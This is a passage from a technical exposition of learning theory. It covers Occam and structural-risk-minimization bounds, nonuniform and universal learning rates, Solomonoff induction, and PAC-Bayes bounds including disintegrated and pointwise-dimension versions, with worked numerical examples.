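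The proof of the converse takes any algorithm that learns the problem and runs it on only √n of the n examples. Replacing an unused example doesn't change the output, so the average change over all n replacements is of order 1/√n. The unused examples also act as a held-out test set, which keeps the generalization gap small. The new algorithm still learns, but more slowly, because it would use only a thousand of a million examples. This proves that a stable algorithm exists, but nobody would want to run the one it constructs. The theorem therefore classifies problems and is much less informative about the algorithms people use.

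Some successful algorithms are not even stable. One example again uses finite sets of points, where the loss is 1 if a new point falls in the set. The algorithm returns the sample itself, unless some point occurs twice, in which case it returns the empty set. Under a continuous distribution, its output has an empirical risk of 1 and a risk of 0, the largest possible gap. When a large sample from a discrete distribution has no repeats, the sampled points have little total probability, so the risk is again close to 0. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that this algorithm learns under every distribution.

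## Prior weights over countably many hypotheses, and learning without a uniform rate

In binary classification, no algorithm can learn a class of infinite VC dimension at a single rate that holds for every distribution. Polynomial classifiers of all degrees form such a class, yet people routinely fit polynomials of unknown degree. An algorithm can learn the whole class if its guarantee may be tighter for some hypotheses than for others, but someone must choose those hypotheses before seeing the sample.

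### Splitting the failure probability

For a finite class, the union bound gives each of M hypotheses an equal share, δ/M, of the tolerated failure probability. An infinite list of hypotheses rules out equal shares but not unequal ones. Before drawing the sample, assign each hypothesis h a weight p(h) so that the weights add up to at most 1. Then apply Hoeffding's inequality to each h with p(h)·δ in place of δ. Except with probability p(h)·δ,

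gap(h) ≤ √( (ln(1/p(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The failure probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the inequality holds for every h at once. This is the Occam bound. For a hypothesis of weight p, it contains the term ln(1/p), and it reduces to the finite-class bound when M hypotheses each have weight 1/M.

With 1,000 examples, 95% confidence and a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, ln(1/p) is 6.93 and ln(1/δ) is 3.00. Dividing their sum by 2,000 and taking the square root gives a bound of about 0.070, compared with 0.039 for a single hypothesis fixed in advance. Each further halving of the weight adds 0.69 to the sum, so the bound stays below 1 until the weight falls to about 2⁻²⁸⁸¹. At any sample size, only finitely many hypotheses can have an informative bound, because the weights add up to at most 1, but more data extends informative bounds to hypotheses with smaller weights.

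Binary codes are a convenient source of weights. If no codeword is the beginning of another, a hypothesis with a codeword of ℓ bits can have weight 2⁻ˡ, and the weights sum to at most 1. Bounds for compressed language models use the same calculation. Hypotheses with shorter descriptions get tighter bounds, which is why the result is called the Occam bound. But Sterkenburg points out that description length depends on the language. A language that gave its shortest codewords to the most complicated hypotheses would yield an equally valid bound.

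Two priors can therefore rank the same hypotheses in opposite orders. Suppose classifiers f and g each err on 5% of the 1,000 examples. If a prior gives f weight 2⁻³ and g weight 2⁻⁴⁰, the guaranteed risks are 10.0% for f and 17.4% for g. Swapping the weights swaps the guarantees. Each prior's guarantees hold at 95% confidence, and nothing in the sample favors one prior over the other. Averaging the priors gives each classifier a weight just above 2⁻⁴ and a guaranteed risk of 10.4%. Averaging two priors never adds more than ln 2 to the numerator.

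A user must choose the prior before seeing the sample. Otherwise, they could put all the weight on the memorizer once it had fit the data and compute a bound of 0.039 for a classifier whose gap is 1. Philosophers of science call a version of this the subfamily problem. After seeing the data, one can always name a class that contains only a perfectly fitting curve. Sterkenburg answers that the guarantee concerns the probability of samples not yet drawn, relative to classes and weights already chosen.

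### Structural risk minimization

Only countably many hypotheses can have positive weight, so weights on single hypotheses do not cover even the class of linear classifiers, which is uncountable. PAC-Bayes bounds address this by using the prior mass near a hypothesis. An older method, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis published in 1974, puts the weights on whole classes instead.

Let H₁, H₂, … be classes of finite VC dimension, with weights w(k) that add up to at most 1. Each class has a uniform bound εₖ(n, δ). Applying each bound with failure probability w(k)·δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the training error and true error of every hypothesis in every Hₖ differ by at most εₖ(n, w(k)·δ). Let ε(h) be the smallest of these bounds among the classes that contain h.

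For polynomial classifiers on one numerical feature, let Hₖ contain the classifiers that predict +1 wherever some polynomial of degree at most k is non-negative. Such a polynomial can produce any labels on k + 1 points. It cannot produce alternating labels on k + 2 points, because that would take k + 1 changes of sign. The VC dimension of Hₖ is therefore k + 1, and the union of all the Hₖ has infinite VC dimension. With weights w(k) = 2⁻ᵏ, the ghost-sample bound from the previous section becomes

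εₖ = √( (8/n) · ( ln mₖ(2n) + k·ln 2 + ln(4/δ) ) ),

where mₖ is the growth function of Hₖ. With 100,000 examples and 95% confidence, this is 0.038 for degree 1 and 0.098 for degree 10. Without the weight term k·ln 2, the values would be 0.037 and 0.095. Nearly all of the difference between the degrees comes from the capacity of the classes.

Structural risk minimization picks the hypothesis h_S that minimizes R̂(h) + ε(h). On the samples where all the bounds hold, three steps compare it with any other hypothesis h in the union:

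R(h_S) ≤ R̂(h_S) + ε(h_S) ≤ R̂(h) + ε(h) ≤ R(h) + 2ε(h).

The first and last steps use the bounds on the gaps, and the middle one holds because h_S minimizes the sum. Since h was arbitrary, the risk of h_S is at most the smallest value of R(h) + 2ε(h) over all h. This is called an oracle inequality because only an oracle who knew the distribution could identify the h that attains the minimum. The learner does about as well as if it had been given the right degree in advance, apart from the small amount the weights add to the bound.

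The amount of data needed depends on the target. If the best polynomial has degree 1, about 56,000 examples guarantee a risk within 0.1 of the best, at 95% confidence. If it has degree 10, the inequality requires about 430,000, and no single sample size is enough for every degree. Plain empirical risk minimization over the union has no such guarantee, because a polynomial of degree n − 1 can fit any labels on n distinct points, even random ones. Sterkenburg proves that on any class of infinite VC dimension, empirical risk minimization cannot achieve a rate that depends only on the target hypothesis.

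### Which classes allow a rate for each hypothesis

A class is nonuniformly learnable if there is an algorithm whose output, for each hypothesis h in the class, has risk at most ε above that of h with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the sample is large enough. The required sample size may depend on ε, δ and h, but not on the distribution. Benedek and Itai introduced this notion in 1988. A class of binary classifiers is nonuniformly learnable exactly when it is a countable union of classes of finite VC dimension.

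The oracle inequality proves that such a union is sufficient. Any h in the union belongs to some Hₖ, and for that k the bound εₖ(n, w(k)·δ) goes to zero as n grows, at a rate that does not depend on the distribution.

For the converse, suppose an algorithm learns the class nonuniformly. Let Hₙ be the set of hypotheses h for which n examples are enough for the algorithm's risk to come within 0.1 of R(h) with probability at least 0.9, whatever the distribution. Every hypothesis belongs to Hₙ for some n, so these countably many sets cover the class. If Hₙ shattered a set of 2n points, then by the coin-tossing argument from the previous section there would be a distribution on which some member of Hₙ has zero risk but the algorithm's expected risk is at least 0.25. But by the definition of Hₙ, that expected risk is at most 0.2. So Hₙ shatters no set of 2n points, and its VC dimension is finite.

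The memorizer's class passes this test because the classifiers h_A in which A has at most k points form a class of VC dimension k, and there are countably many values of k. After n examples the memorizer uses a set A of n points, so structural risk minimization gives it the bound for VC dimension n, which is valid but vacuous.

The class of all binary classifiers on the whole numbers is not a countable union of classes with finite VC dimension. If it were a union of classes H₁, H₂, … with finite VC dimensions d₁, d₂, …, we could divide the whole numbers into consecutive blocks, with dₖ + 1 numbers in the k-th block. Hₖ cannot shatter the k-th block, so some labeling of that block is missing from Hₖ. Taking one such missing labeling for each block defines a classifier on all the whole numbers. This classifier differs from every member of Hₖ on the k-th block, so it belongs to none of the classes,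 which contradicts the assumption that their union contains every classifier.

### Rates that depend on the distribution

A still weaker guarantee lets the rate depend on the distribution. *A Theory of Universal Learning*, by Bousquet, Hanneke, Moran, van Handel and Yehudayoff, classifies the possible rates for realizable distributions, those for which the class contains hypotheses with risk arbitrarily close to zero. A class is learnable at rate r(n) if a single algorithm has expected risk at most C·r(cn) for every realizable distribution, where the constants C and c may vary with the distribution. For every class of at least three hypotheses, the best rate is either exponential (e⁻ⁿ), linear (1/n) or arbitrarily slow.

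Threshold classifiers show the difference between the first two. If the threshold and the inputs are whole numbers, the learner can label every possible input correctly once the sample contains the nearest possible inputs on either side of the threshold. The chance of missing an input of probability q in n draws is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls exponentially with n. With q = 0.001, it is 37% after 1,000 examples and about 0.005% after 10,000. On the real line, a uniform sample always leaves an interval of length around 1/n in which the threshold could lie, and the risk shrinks no faster than 1/n.

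Learning is arbitrarily slow when the expected risk goes to zero for every realizable distribution, but for any algorithm and any rate, however slow, there is a distribution on which the algorithm learns more slowly than that rate. The class of all classifiers on the whole numbers behaves this way.

The characterization uses a game in which an adversary presents inputs one at a time, the learner predicts each label, and the adversary then reveals a label that is still consistent with some hypothesis. A Littlestone tree is a plan for the adversary, with an input at each node and a branch for each of the two labels. For every finite path, some hypothesis agrees with all its labels. For thresholds on the real line, the adversary can keep bisecting the remaining interval forever, so an infinite tree exists. For whole-number thresholds, the first input labeled +1 leaves finitely many candidates,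 so no infinite tree exists. The best rate is exponential if the class has no infinite Littlestone tree, linear if it has one but no infinite VCL tree, and arbitrarily slow if it has an infinite VCL tree. The nodes of a VCL tree hold larger and larger sets of points that the class can label in every way.

Universal rates and nonuniform learnability do not line up, as these examples show.

| Class | Finite VC dimension | Nonuniformly learnable | Best universal rate |
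|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds at whole numbers, whole-number inputs | Yes | Yes | Exponential |
| Thresholds on the real line | Yes | Yes | Linear |
| Inputs in separate blocks of 1, 2, 3, … points; each hypothesis marks a subset of one block | No | Yes | Exponential |
| Inputs are finite sets of real numbers; each hypothesis marks the sets containing one number y | No | No | Exponential |
| Polynomials of every degree | No | Yes | Arbitrarily slow |
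| All classifiers on the whole numbers | No | No | Arbitrarily slow |

In the fourth class, once an input is labeled +1, y must be one of the finitely many numbers in that set, which explains the exponential rate. But y can take uncountably many values, so any division of the class into countably many parts has a part with infinitely many hypotheses, and every infinite part has infinite VC dimension.

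Each polynomial has its own rate, but the class as a whole has none. Suppose, for example, that the inputs are whole numbers, each with a label fixed by a single coin toss. For any chosen number, some polynomial matches all the labels up to it, so the risk in the class comes arbitrarily close to zero and the distribution is realizable. No polynomial matches all of the labels, because a polynomial changes sign only finitely often. The learner must therefore keep moving to higher degrees as the data accumulate, and the guarantee for each degree does not limit how long this takes.

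Universal rates describe learning curves better than the PAC model does, because in practice the distribution stays fixed as the sample grows. They do not certify a model, because their constants depend on the unknown distribution. They also require special algorithms, because for some classes with an exponential rate, a badly chosen empirical risk minimizer learns arbitrarily slowly. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) extends the definitions to data that no hypothesis fits perfectly. For online learning, *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (2023) proves a counterpart of the nonuniform theorem, with classes of finite Littlestone dimension replacing classes of finite VC dimension.

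### What justifies the weights

The Occam bound and the oracle inequality hold for any weights fixed in advance, so their proofs give no reason to prefer one choice. Sterkenburg still defends a preference for small classes as a strategy that does not assume the truth is simple. The polynomial example supports this. For polynomials of degree at most 10 and 100,000 training examples, a single uniform bound is 0.0947 for every classifier. Structural risk minimization with weight 1/2 on the linear classifiers and 1/2 on the full class lowers the bound to 0.038 for linear classifiers and raises it to 0.0950 for the rest, so the possible gain is almost two hundred times the possible loss.

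This argument supports starting with some small class but does not identify which one. Ebtekar and colleagues recall that flipping every hypothesis's prediction wherever any fixed function equals 1 leaves the VC dimension of the class unchanged. Doing this to the linear classifiers produces a class with the same VC dimension built around an arbitrary pattern, and the arithmetic above applies equally to it.

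Their No Free Lunch argument shows this by counting. Suppose a learner has seen the values of a function at m of its N inputs, and each value is one of K possibilities. Exactly Kᴺ⁻ᵐ functions agree with the observations, and at any unseen input they divide equally among the K values. In the previous section's example, where a line and a cubic both fit the values observed at 4, 8 and 11, about 288 quintillion functions on the integers 0 to 18 agree with the data, about 15 quintillion for each of the 19 possible values of f(0). A uniform prior over all functions therefore leaves every value of f(0) equally probable, however many other values the learner has seen. A prior spread over only the lines or only the cubics does determine the prediction, but the penalty in the Occam bound is the same for each member of either family, ln 361, or about 5.9.

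Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience alone cannot show which priors work, because learning a prior from past problems is itself a learning problem. If the problem's number is the input and its entire solution is the label, the same count applies, and every possible next solution is equally represented among the functions that fit the past solutions. They also consider evolution in an infinite population of creatures, each of which computes one function and survives a day only if it gives the right answer. If the initial population represents all functions equally, the creatures that survive the tests at 4, 8 and 11 do no better than chance on the fourth day.

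The count gives every function equal weight, and whether that matters for actual data is debatable. But anyone who thinks some functions are more plausible than others already has a prior, and its source still needs to be explained.

### The answer from universal induction

Ebtekar and colleagues propose Solomonoff induction, a method from the 1960s that predicts a sequence of bits by mixing the predictions of all computer programs, with more weight on shorter ones. Its guarantee resembles the Occam bound. Let νᵢ(x) be the probability that program i assigns to a sequence x, and let wᵢ be the program's weight. The mixture assigns x the probability ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ·νᵢ(x), which is at least wᵢ·νᵢ(x) for each i. Taking logarithms,

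log(1/ξ(x)) ≤ log(1/νᵢ(x)) + log(1/wᵢ).

The quantity log(1/ν(x)) is the total log loss of the predictor ν on the sequence x, and it is larger when ν gives x a lower probability. A program of weight 2⁻¹⁰ can therefore beat the mixture by at most ten bits in total, however long the sequence is. The inequality holds for every sequence, without assuming random sampling. It limits how far the mixture's loss exceeds a rival's, whereas the Occam bound limits how far the risk exceeds the training error.

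The penalty log(1/wᵢ) again depends on the language. Ebtekar and colleagues cite McGregor, Herrmann, Neth and Sterkenburg as critics of this dependence. They also cite Leike and Hutter's result that a suitable choice of universal computer can give sequences of any fixed length almost any prior. They respond by giving up on absolute simplicity and using a prior that favors programs that are short for a computer with access to all the information the learner already has, such as a snapshot of the web. A short command can then retrieve the text of *Hamlet* but not next year's sports results. They prove that a rival can outpredict this mixture only to the extent that the rival's code contains extra information about the data, up to a constant, and that no short program can create such information. On the 19 points, a learner can pick out the line f(x) = x after one example, but could not have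 singled out the fitting cubic without already knowing all three examples.

This makes the prior depend on the available information instead of on a choice of language, which is less arbitrary because the learner does not choose that information. The theorem still does not guarantee that the data follow any short program. If the cubic is true, the mixture predicts badly, as does every other learner who does not already know the answer.

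The method's incomputability is harder to dismiss. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives probability at most 1/2. The sequence is computable, so some program predicts it perfectly, but the given predictor loses at least one bit at every step. No computable predictor can therefore keep up with all computable predictors. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) concludes that computable approximations lose the universal convergence that made the method attractive, even though the priors of different universal computers converge as data accumulate.

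Ebtekar and colleagues accept that the method is an ideal rather than an algorithm, and note that their theorem fails for the 0–1 loss, which most of the bounds above use. Some sequence makes the universal predictor wrong on every bit, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time on that sequence. They doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally but have no bound that excludes it.

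### Replacing the weights with a count

Another approach keeps the division into classes but drops the weights. Pour and Ben-David (2026), in *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes*, object that structural risk minimization gives a poor bound whenever the good hypothesis happens to sit in a class of low weight. They replace ln(1/w(k)) with the logarithm of τ(2n), where τ(m) is the largest number of classes in the collection that one can tell apart by the labelings they produce on m points. With high probability, the risk of their learner exceeds the lowest risk in any class Hₖ by at most a constant times

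√( ( (dₖ + ln τ(2n))·ln² n + ln(1/δ) ) / n ),

where dₖ is the VC dimension of Hₖ. The term with τ is the same for every class.

On 2n points, polynomials of degree 2n − 1 and higher all produce every labeling, so at most 2n degrees give distinct sets of labelings, and ln τ(2n) is at most 12.2 for 100,000 examples. The weights 2⁻ᵏ give a penalty of 6.9 at degree 10 and 69 at degree 100. The improvement is slight here because capacity dominates the bound, and because weights that fall more slowly, such as 1/(k(k+1)), would give a penalty of only 9.2 at degree 100.

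The gain is larger when a class is rich in general but simple on the actual data. Pour and Ben-David construct a sequence of classes with VC dimensions 1, 2, 3, … on which standard structural risk minimization can fail. For every choice of weights and every sample size n, there is a distribution on which its risk is 1/2 with high probability, while the risk of their learner is of order (ln n)/√n. The good hypothesis is so far down the sequence that its penalty outweighs its perfect fit. This is consistent with the oracle inequality because the bad distribution changes with the sample size.

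The learner trains on many subsets of the sample, tests each result on the examples left out, and adds a penalty that grows with the size of the subset. A class that needs few examples on the actual data therefore gets a small penalty, even if no one predicted that it would need few. The method suits assumptions with an unknown parameter, such as "inputs closer than r have the same label", where structural risk minimization would need a list of candidate values of r and a weight for each. Searching over subsets would take a lot of computation in practice, and the theorem does not specify its constant.

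The user must still choose how to group the hypotheses into classes. If every hypothesis is its own class, τ is the growth function of the whole collection, and the bound is vacuous at every sample size when the collection has infinite VC dimension.

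## PAC-Bayes bounds and the prior mass near a hypothesis

When a prior is spread evenly over a continuous parameter, each hypothesis has zero prior mass, so its penalty in the Occam bound is infinite. But intervals of parameter values have positive mass, and hypotheses with nearly equal parameters usually have nearly equal losses. PAC-Bayes bounds, which date from work by Shawe-Taylor and Williamson in 1997 and McAllester in 1998, use these facts by applying to distributions over hypotheses instead of individual hypotheses.

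### Posterior and KL divergence

The user again fixes a prior π over the class before drawing the sample. A posterior ρ is any distribution over the class that the learner chooses after seeing the sample, and it need not come from Bayes' rule. To predict with a posterior, the learner draws a fresh hypothesis from ρ for each new input, so the posterior's risk is the average risk E_ρ R(h).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior departs from the prior:

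KL(ρ‖π) = E_ρ [ ln( ρ(h)/π(h) ) ],

with densities in place of probabilities when the class is continuous. It is never negative, it is zero only when ρ equals π, and it is infinite if ρ puts mass where π has none. Suppose ρ is the prior restricted to some set A and rescaled so that its total mass is 1. The ratio ρ(h)/π(h) is then 1/π(A) throughout A, and the divergence is ln(1/π(A)). With a uniform prior over a million hypotheses, a posterior on a single one has a divergence of 13.8, and a posterior spread evenly over a thousand of them has a divergence of 6.9.

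### A PAC-Bayes bound and its proof

The simplest bound to prove is due to Olivier Catoni. Fix a number λ > 0 in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior ρ at once,

E_ρ gap(h) ≤ ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ + λ/(8n).

The proof below rearranges the one given by Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*. It starts with a change of measure, which replaces an average over the posterior by an average over the prior. For any function f of the hypothesis,

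ln E_π [ e^f(h) ] ≥ ln E_ρ [ e^f(h) · π(h)/ρ(h) ] ≥ E_ρ f(h) − KL(ρ‖π).

The left-hand inequality holds because multiplying by π/ρ turns a ρ-average into a π-average over the hypotheses that ρ can produce. The other is Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Taking f(h) = λ·gap(h) gives, for every sample and every posterior,

λ · E_ρ gap(h) ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln Z(S), where Z(S) = E_π [ e^(λ·gap(h)) ].

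The posterior no longer appears in Z(S), so a single bound on Z(S) covers all posteriors, including any the learner picks after seeing the sample.

Next comes the average of Z(S) over samples. It is a double average, over hypotheses drawn from the prior and then over samples, and the proof exchanges the order:

E_S E_π [ e^(λ·gap(h)) ] = E_π E_S [ e^(λ·gap(h)) ] ≤ e^(λ²/(8n)).

On the right, the inner average is over samples with h fixed, so Hoeffding's lemma bounds the average of e^(λ·gap(h)) by e^(λ²/(8n)). Swapping the two averages is the only step that requires the prior π to be independent of the sample S. If π depended on S, the average over hypotheses could not be moved outside the average over samples.

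By Markov's inequality, a positive random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, ln Z(S) ≤ λ²/(8n) + ln(1/δ). Dividing by λ gives the bound.

If ρ puts all its mass on one hypothesis h, the divergence is ln(1/π(h)). With a uniform prior on M hypotheses and the best λ, the result is exactly the finite-class bound from the union bound. In general, though, the best λ depends on the divergence, which the user learns only after training, and λ must be fixed before. One remedy is a union bound over a short list of values of λ. Li and Xu need eight values for 1,000 examples. Another is to run the same proof with a different function in the exponent. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote*, quote the resulting bound by Seeger and Maurer:

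kl( E_ρ R̂(h) ‖ E_ρ R(h) ) ≤ ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n,

where kl(p‖q) is the divergence between two coins that come up heads with probabilities p and q. Since kl(p‖q) is at least 2(p − q)², this implies

E_ρ gap(h) ≤ √( ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / (2n) ).

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, ln(2√n/δ) is 7.14. In the class of a million hypotheses, the bound is 0.102 for a posterior on one hypothesis and 0.084 for a posterior spread evenly over a thousand. Spreading the posterior thus recovers some of the tightness that the union bound loses by counting near-duplicates separately. If a thousand networks do equally well on the sample, a learner with no reason to prefer one gets a tighter guarantee by drawing among them at random.

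For a given λ, the posterior that minimizes Catoni's bound is the Gibbs posterior, which multiplies the prior weight of each hypothesis by e^(−λ·R̂(h)) and rescales. A large λ concentrates it on hypotheses with low training error, and a small λ leaves it close to the prior. It can be hard to compute, so for models with real-valued parameters people often restrict both distributions to Gaussians. If a parameter has prior mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and posterior mean m and standard deviation s, it adds

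m²/(2σ²) + ½·( s²/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/s²) )

to the divergence. Moving the mean by one prior standard deviation costs 0.5, and pinning the parameter down to a tenth of its prior spread costs 1.8. A model with many parameters gets a good bound only if most of them can stay vague without hurting its predictions.

### What breaks when the prior follows the data

Suppose a user sees 1,000 examples and then sets both prior and posterior to a point mass on the memorizer, which is right on those examples and wrong on all other inputs. The divergence is then zero, and the square-root formula gives a bound of 0.060 on the gap, which is actually 1. Seeger and Maurer's form is even further off, because with no training errors it gives a risk bound below 0.8%.

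Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, locate the error by separating the parts of the proof. The change of measure and Markov's inequality work for any prior, even one that depends on the sample. For the function f = 2n·gap(h)², they give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

2n · ( E_ρ gap(h) )² ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(ξ/δ),

where ξ is the average of e^f when one draws a sample and then a hypothesis from the prior. A prior that is independent of the sample allows the exchange, which leads to ξ ≤ 2√n, or about 63 for 1,000 examples. For the user's prior, the gap is 1 on every sample, so ξ is e^2000. Putting this into the inequality gives a bound of 1.001, which is correct and vacuous.

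The formula failed because it used 63 in place of e^2000. Each fixed classifier h_A in the memorizer's class has a gap of zero on almost every sample, so averaging over samples first gives e^0 = 1. But a prior that depends on the sample can always put its mass on the one classifier for which that sample is bad, and the average is then taken over that classifier alone. Some priors computed from data do give valid bounds, but each needs its own argument to control ξ.

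### The average, a single draw, and a fixed predictor

The bounds so far cover the average risk over the posterior, from which we can infer little about any one classifier. If the average risk is 5%, up to a tenth of the posterior mass could be on classifiers that are wrong half the time. *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025) gives the example of breast cancer diagnosis, where a patient needs a consistent answer rather than a new random draw at each visit.

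Disintegrated bounds cover a single draw. The learner runs a fixed algorithm that turns the sample into a posterior ρ_S, draws one hypothesis h from it, and keeps that hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw,

gap(h) ≤ √( ( ln( ρ_S(h)/π(h) ) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / (2n) ).

This proof is shorter than the previous one and applies Markov's inequality directly to the ratio e^f(h)·π(h)/ρ_S(h), whose average over samples and draws is at most ξ. The bound contains the log-ratio log(ρ_S(h)/π(h)) at the drawn hypothesis instead of its average, the KL divergence. Bastian and colleagues also use a version by Viallard and coauthors, whose penalty is the same for every draw and comes from the Rényi divergence, another measure of distance.

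The drawback is that δ now has to cover unlucky draws as well as unlucky samples, and the guarantee holds for one algorithm instead of for all posteriors at once. If a user draws a hundred hypotheses from ρ_S and keeps the one with the fewest training errors, the bound for ρ_S does not apply to that hypothesis, because selecting it this way changes its distribution.

Bounding the risk of a deterministic predictor takes a further argument, usually about the majority vote, which gives each input the label with the most posterior weight. In binary classification, the vote can be wrong only on inputs where classifiers with at least half the weight are wrong, so its risk is at most twice the average risk. This bound doesn't account for the benefit of voting. Suppose three classifiers with equal weight are each wrong on a different third of the inputs. Their average risk is 1/3 and the bound for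 the vote is 2/3, but the vote is always right, because two of the three are correct on every input.

Leblanc and Germain start instead from an identity that holds for any deterministic predictor h. Let a be the average risk of the posterior on inputs where h is right, and b its average risk on inputs where h is wrong. Then E_ρ R = b·R(h) + a·(1 − R(h)), which gives

R(h) = ( E_ρ R − a ) / ( b − a ).

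Setting a = 0 and b = 1/2 recovers the factor of two. In the example with three classifiers, a is 1/3, so the identity gives the correct risk of zero. But a and b depend on the unknown distribution. One can estimate them from the sample for a predictor chosen in advance, but a predictor chosen from the data requires lower bounds that hold for all predictors at once. Leblanc and Germain derive such bounds for majority votes. In their experiments, the guarantees for single classifiers were tighter than popular alternatives by up to a factor of two, sometimes with some loss of accuracy. Bastian and colleagues instead put the posterior on the vector of voting weights, draw one vector, and apply a disintegrated bound to the vote it defines.

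### Pointwise dimension

These methods either choose the predictor at random or rely on the structure of a vote. Li and Xu's pointwise bound covers every hypothesis in the class, including those with zero prior mass. They apply the PAC-Bayes bound to a small neighborhood of the hypothesis and then add the difference between the neighborhood and its center.

Define the distance between two hypotheses as the absolute difference of their gaps, and let B(h, r) be the ball of all hypotheses within distance r of h. The pointwise dimension of h at scale r is

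ln( 1/π(B(h, r)) ),

the logarithm of one over the prior mass of the ball. Now take as posterior the prior restricted to this ball. Its divergence from the prior is exactly the pointwise dimension. Every hypothesis in the ball has a gap within r of gap(h), so gap(h) is at most r more than the average gap over the ball. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, for every h and every r > 0,

gap(h) ≤ r + √( ( ln(1/π(B(h, r))) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / (2n) ).

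The ball depends on the sample because the gaps do. This dependence is harmless because a PAC-Bayes bound holds for all posteriors simultaneously, and only the prior must stay fixed. Li and Xu's own constants differ slightly because they start from the list of values of λ.

Consider a class with one parameter. Outcomes y lie between 0 and 1, hypothesis a always predicts the number a, and the loss is |a − y|. The prior is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. Changing a by an amount t changes the loss on any example by at most t, so it changes both the risk and the empirical risk by at most t and the gap by at most 2t. The ball of radius r around a therefore contains every parameter within r/2 of a, and its prior mass is at least r/2 even at the ends of the interval. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, every hypothesis satisfies

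gap(a) ≤ r + √( ( ln(2/r) + 7.14 ) / 2,000 ).

A radius of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.171, and a radius of 0.01 gives 0.089. The best radius is about 0.003, which gives 0.086. Shrinking the radius to one millionth raises the bound only to 0.104, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the prior mass. At a radius of zero the bound is infinite, as the Occam bound was.

With a different prior, the bound varies from one hypothesis to another. Suppose the user expects a value near 0.5 and puts half the prior mass evenly on the interval from 0.49 to 0.51 and the other half over the whole range. The bound at a = 0.5 falls from 0.084 to 0.073, and the bound at a = 0.9 rises from 0.084 to 0.086.

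When a model has many parameters, the mass of a ball depends on how many of them affect the loss. Suppose a model has 1,000 parameters, each with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Three of them are like the parameter above: changing one by some amount changes the loss by at most that amount. The other 997 together can change the loss by at most 0.001. A ball of radius 0.01 then allows any values for the 997 and restricts each of the three to within about 0.0013 of its value at the center. Its mass is at least one in 420 million, so the pointwise dimension is at most 19.9 and the bound is 0.126. If the ball had to restrict all 1,000 parameters that tightly, the dimension would be about 6,600 and the bound would be vacuous.

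Li and Xu stress that such savings exist only at a finite scale. The term "pointwise dimension" comes from fractal geometry, where it means the limit of the ratio of the logarithm of the ball's mass to the logarithm of the radius, as the radius goes to zero. In this example, all 1,000 parameters contribute to that limit if each of the 997 parameters has a slight effect of its own. For generalization, the relevant radius is the one that minimizes the bound, and effects smaller than that radius do not count.

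The construction also gives a definition of a "flat" solution that does not depend on how the model is parameterized. People have often tried to explain generalization by the flatness of the training loss around the learned weights, but rescaling a network's weights can change that flatness without changing any prediction. A ball defined through losses contains the same predictors before and after the rescaling, and it has the same prior mass if the prior over predictors is the same.

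Li and Xu show that using the prior restricted to a ball as the posterior loses little. For a fixed λ, this choice contributes the sum of two terms to the bound: the radius r and the pointwise dimension divided by λ. Any posterior contributes at least the smaller of these terms, minus (ln 2)/λ. At a radius where the two terms are equal, the ball's contribution is therefore at most twice that of the best posterior, apart from that small correction.

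But the quantity is hard to compute. The distance depends on the unknown true risks, so a user has to replace it with an upper bound, as in the one-parameter example. Simple sampling is also impractical for estimating the prior mass of a ball. In the example with 1,000 parameters, it could take 420 million draws from the prior to hit the ball once. For a neural network, the pointwise dimension has to be derived by analyzing the network's structure.

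### Many scales at once, and covering numbers

The bound uses one radius for each hypothesis. A multiscale version combines all of them. Let the distance now be the square root of the mean squared difference in loss, adding the mean over the sample to the mean over the distribution. Li and Xu prove that for some constant C, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

gap(h) ≤ C·[ α + (1/√n)·∫ √( ln(1/π(B(h, r))) ) dr + √( ln(2 ln(2n)/δ) / n ) ],

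where the integral runs from α to √2 and one may choose α separately for each hypothesis. The proof approximates h by a chain of hypotheses that get closer and closer to it. Two neighbors late in the chain have nearly the same losses, so the difference between their gaps is small and varies little from sample to sample. The chain can afford to distinguish many more hypotheses at that stage than at the start. Fernique and Talagrand developed this kind of integral for Gaussian processes in the 1970s and 1980s.

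The gain from integrating over radii depends on how fast the prior mass of the balls falls as the radius shrinks. For a class with a few parameters, integrating removes little more than a logarithmic factor. For a rich class, the pointwise dimension at radius r may grow like d/r². A single radius then gives a bound of order (d/n)^(1/4), whereas the integral gives √(d/n) times a logarithm. With d = 1 and n = 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the bounds are 0.20 and 0.06.

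Older bounds of this type use covering numbers. The covering number N(r) is the smallest number of balls of radius r, centered in the class, that together contain the whole class. It is a single number for the class, but pointwise dimension reproduces it when the user picks the prior to make the worst hypothesis as good as possible:

ln N(2r) ≤ min over π of max over h of ln( 1/π(B(h, r)) ) ≤ ln N(r).

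The upper bound comes from a prior that puts equal weight on the centers of a smallest cover. Every hypothesis lies within r of some center, so its ball has mass at least 1/N(r). The lower bound uses a largest possible set of hypotheses that are all more than 2r apart. Every hypothesis is within 2r of a member of this set, so the set has at least N(2r) members. The balls of radius r around the members do not overlap, so under any prior their masses add up to at most 1, and at least one ball has mass at most 1/N(2r).

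Pointwise dimension therefore gives roughly a covering bound when the user has no expectations about which hypothesis training will return. A user with expectations can choose a prior that lowers the bound for some hypotheses and raises it for others, as the prior centered on 0.5 does.

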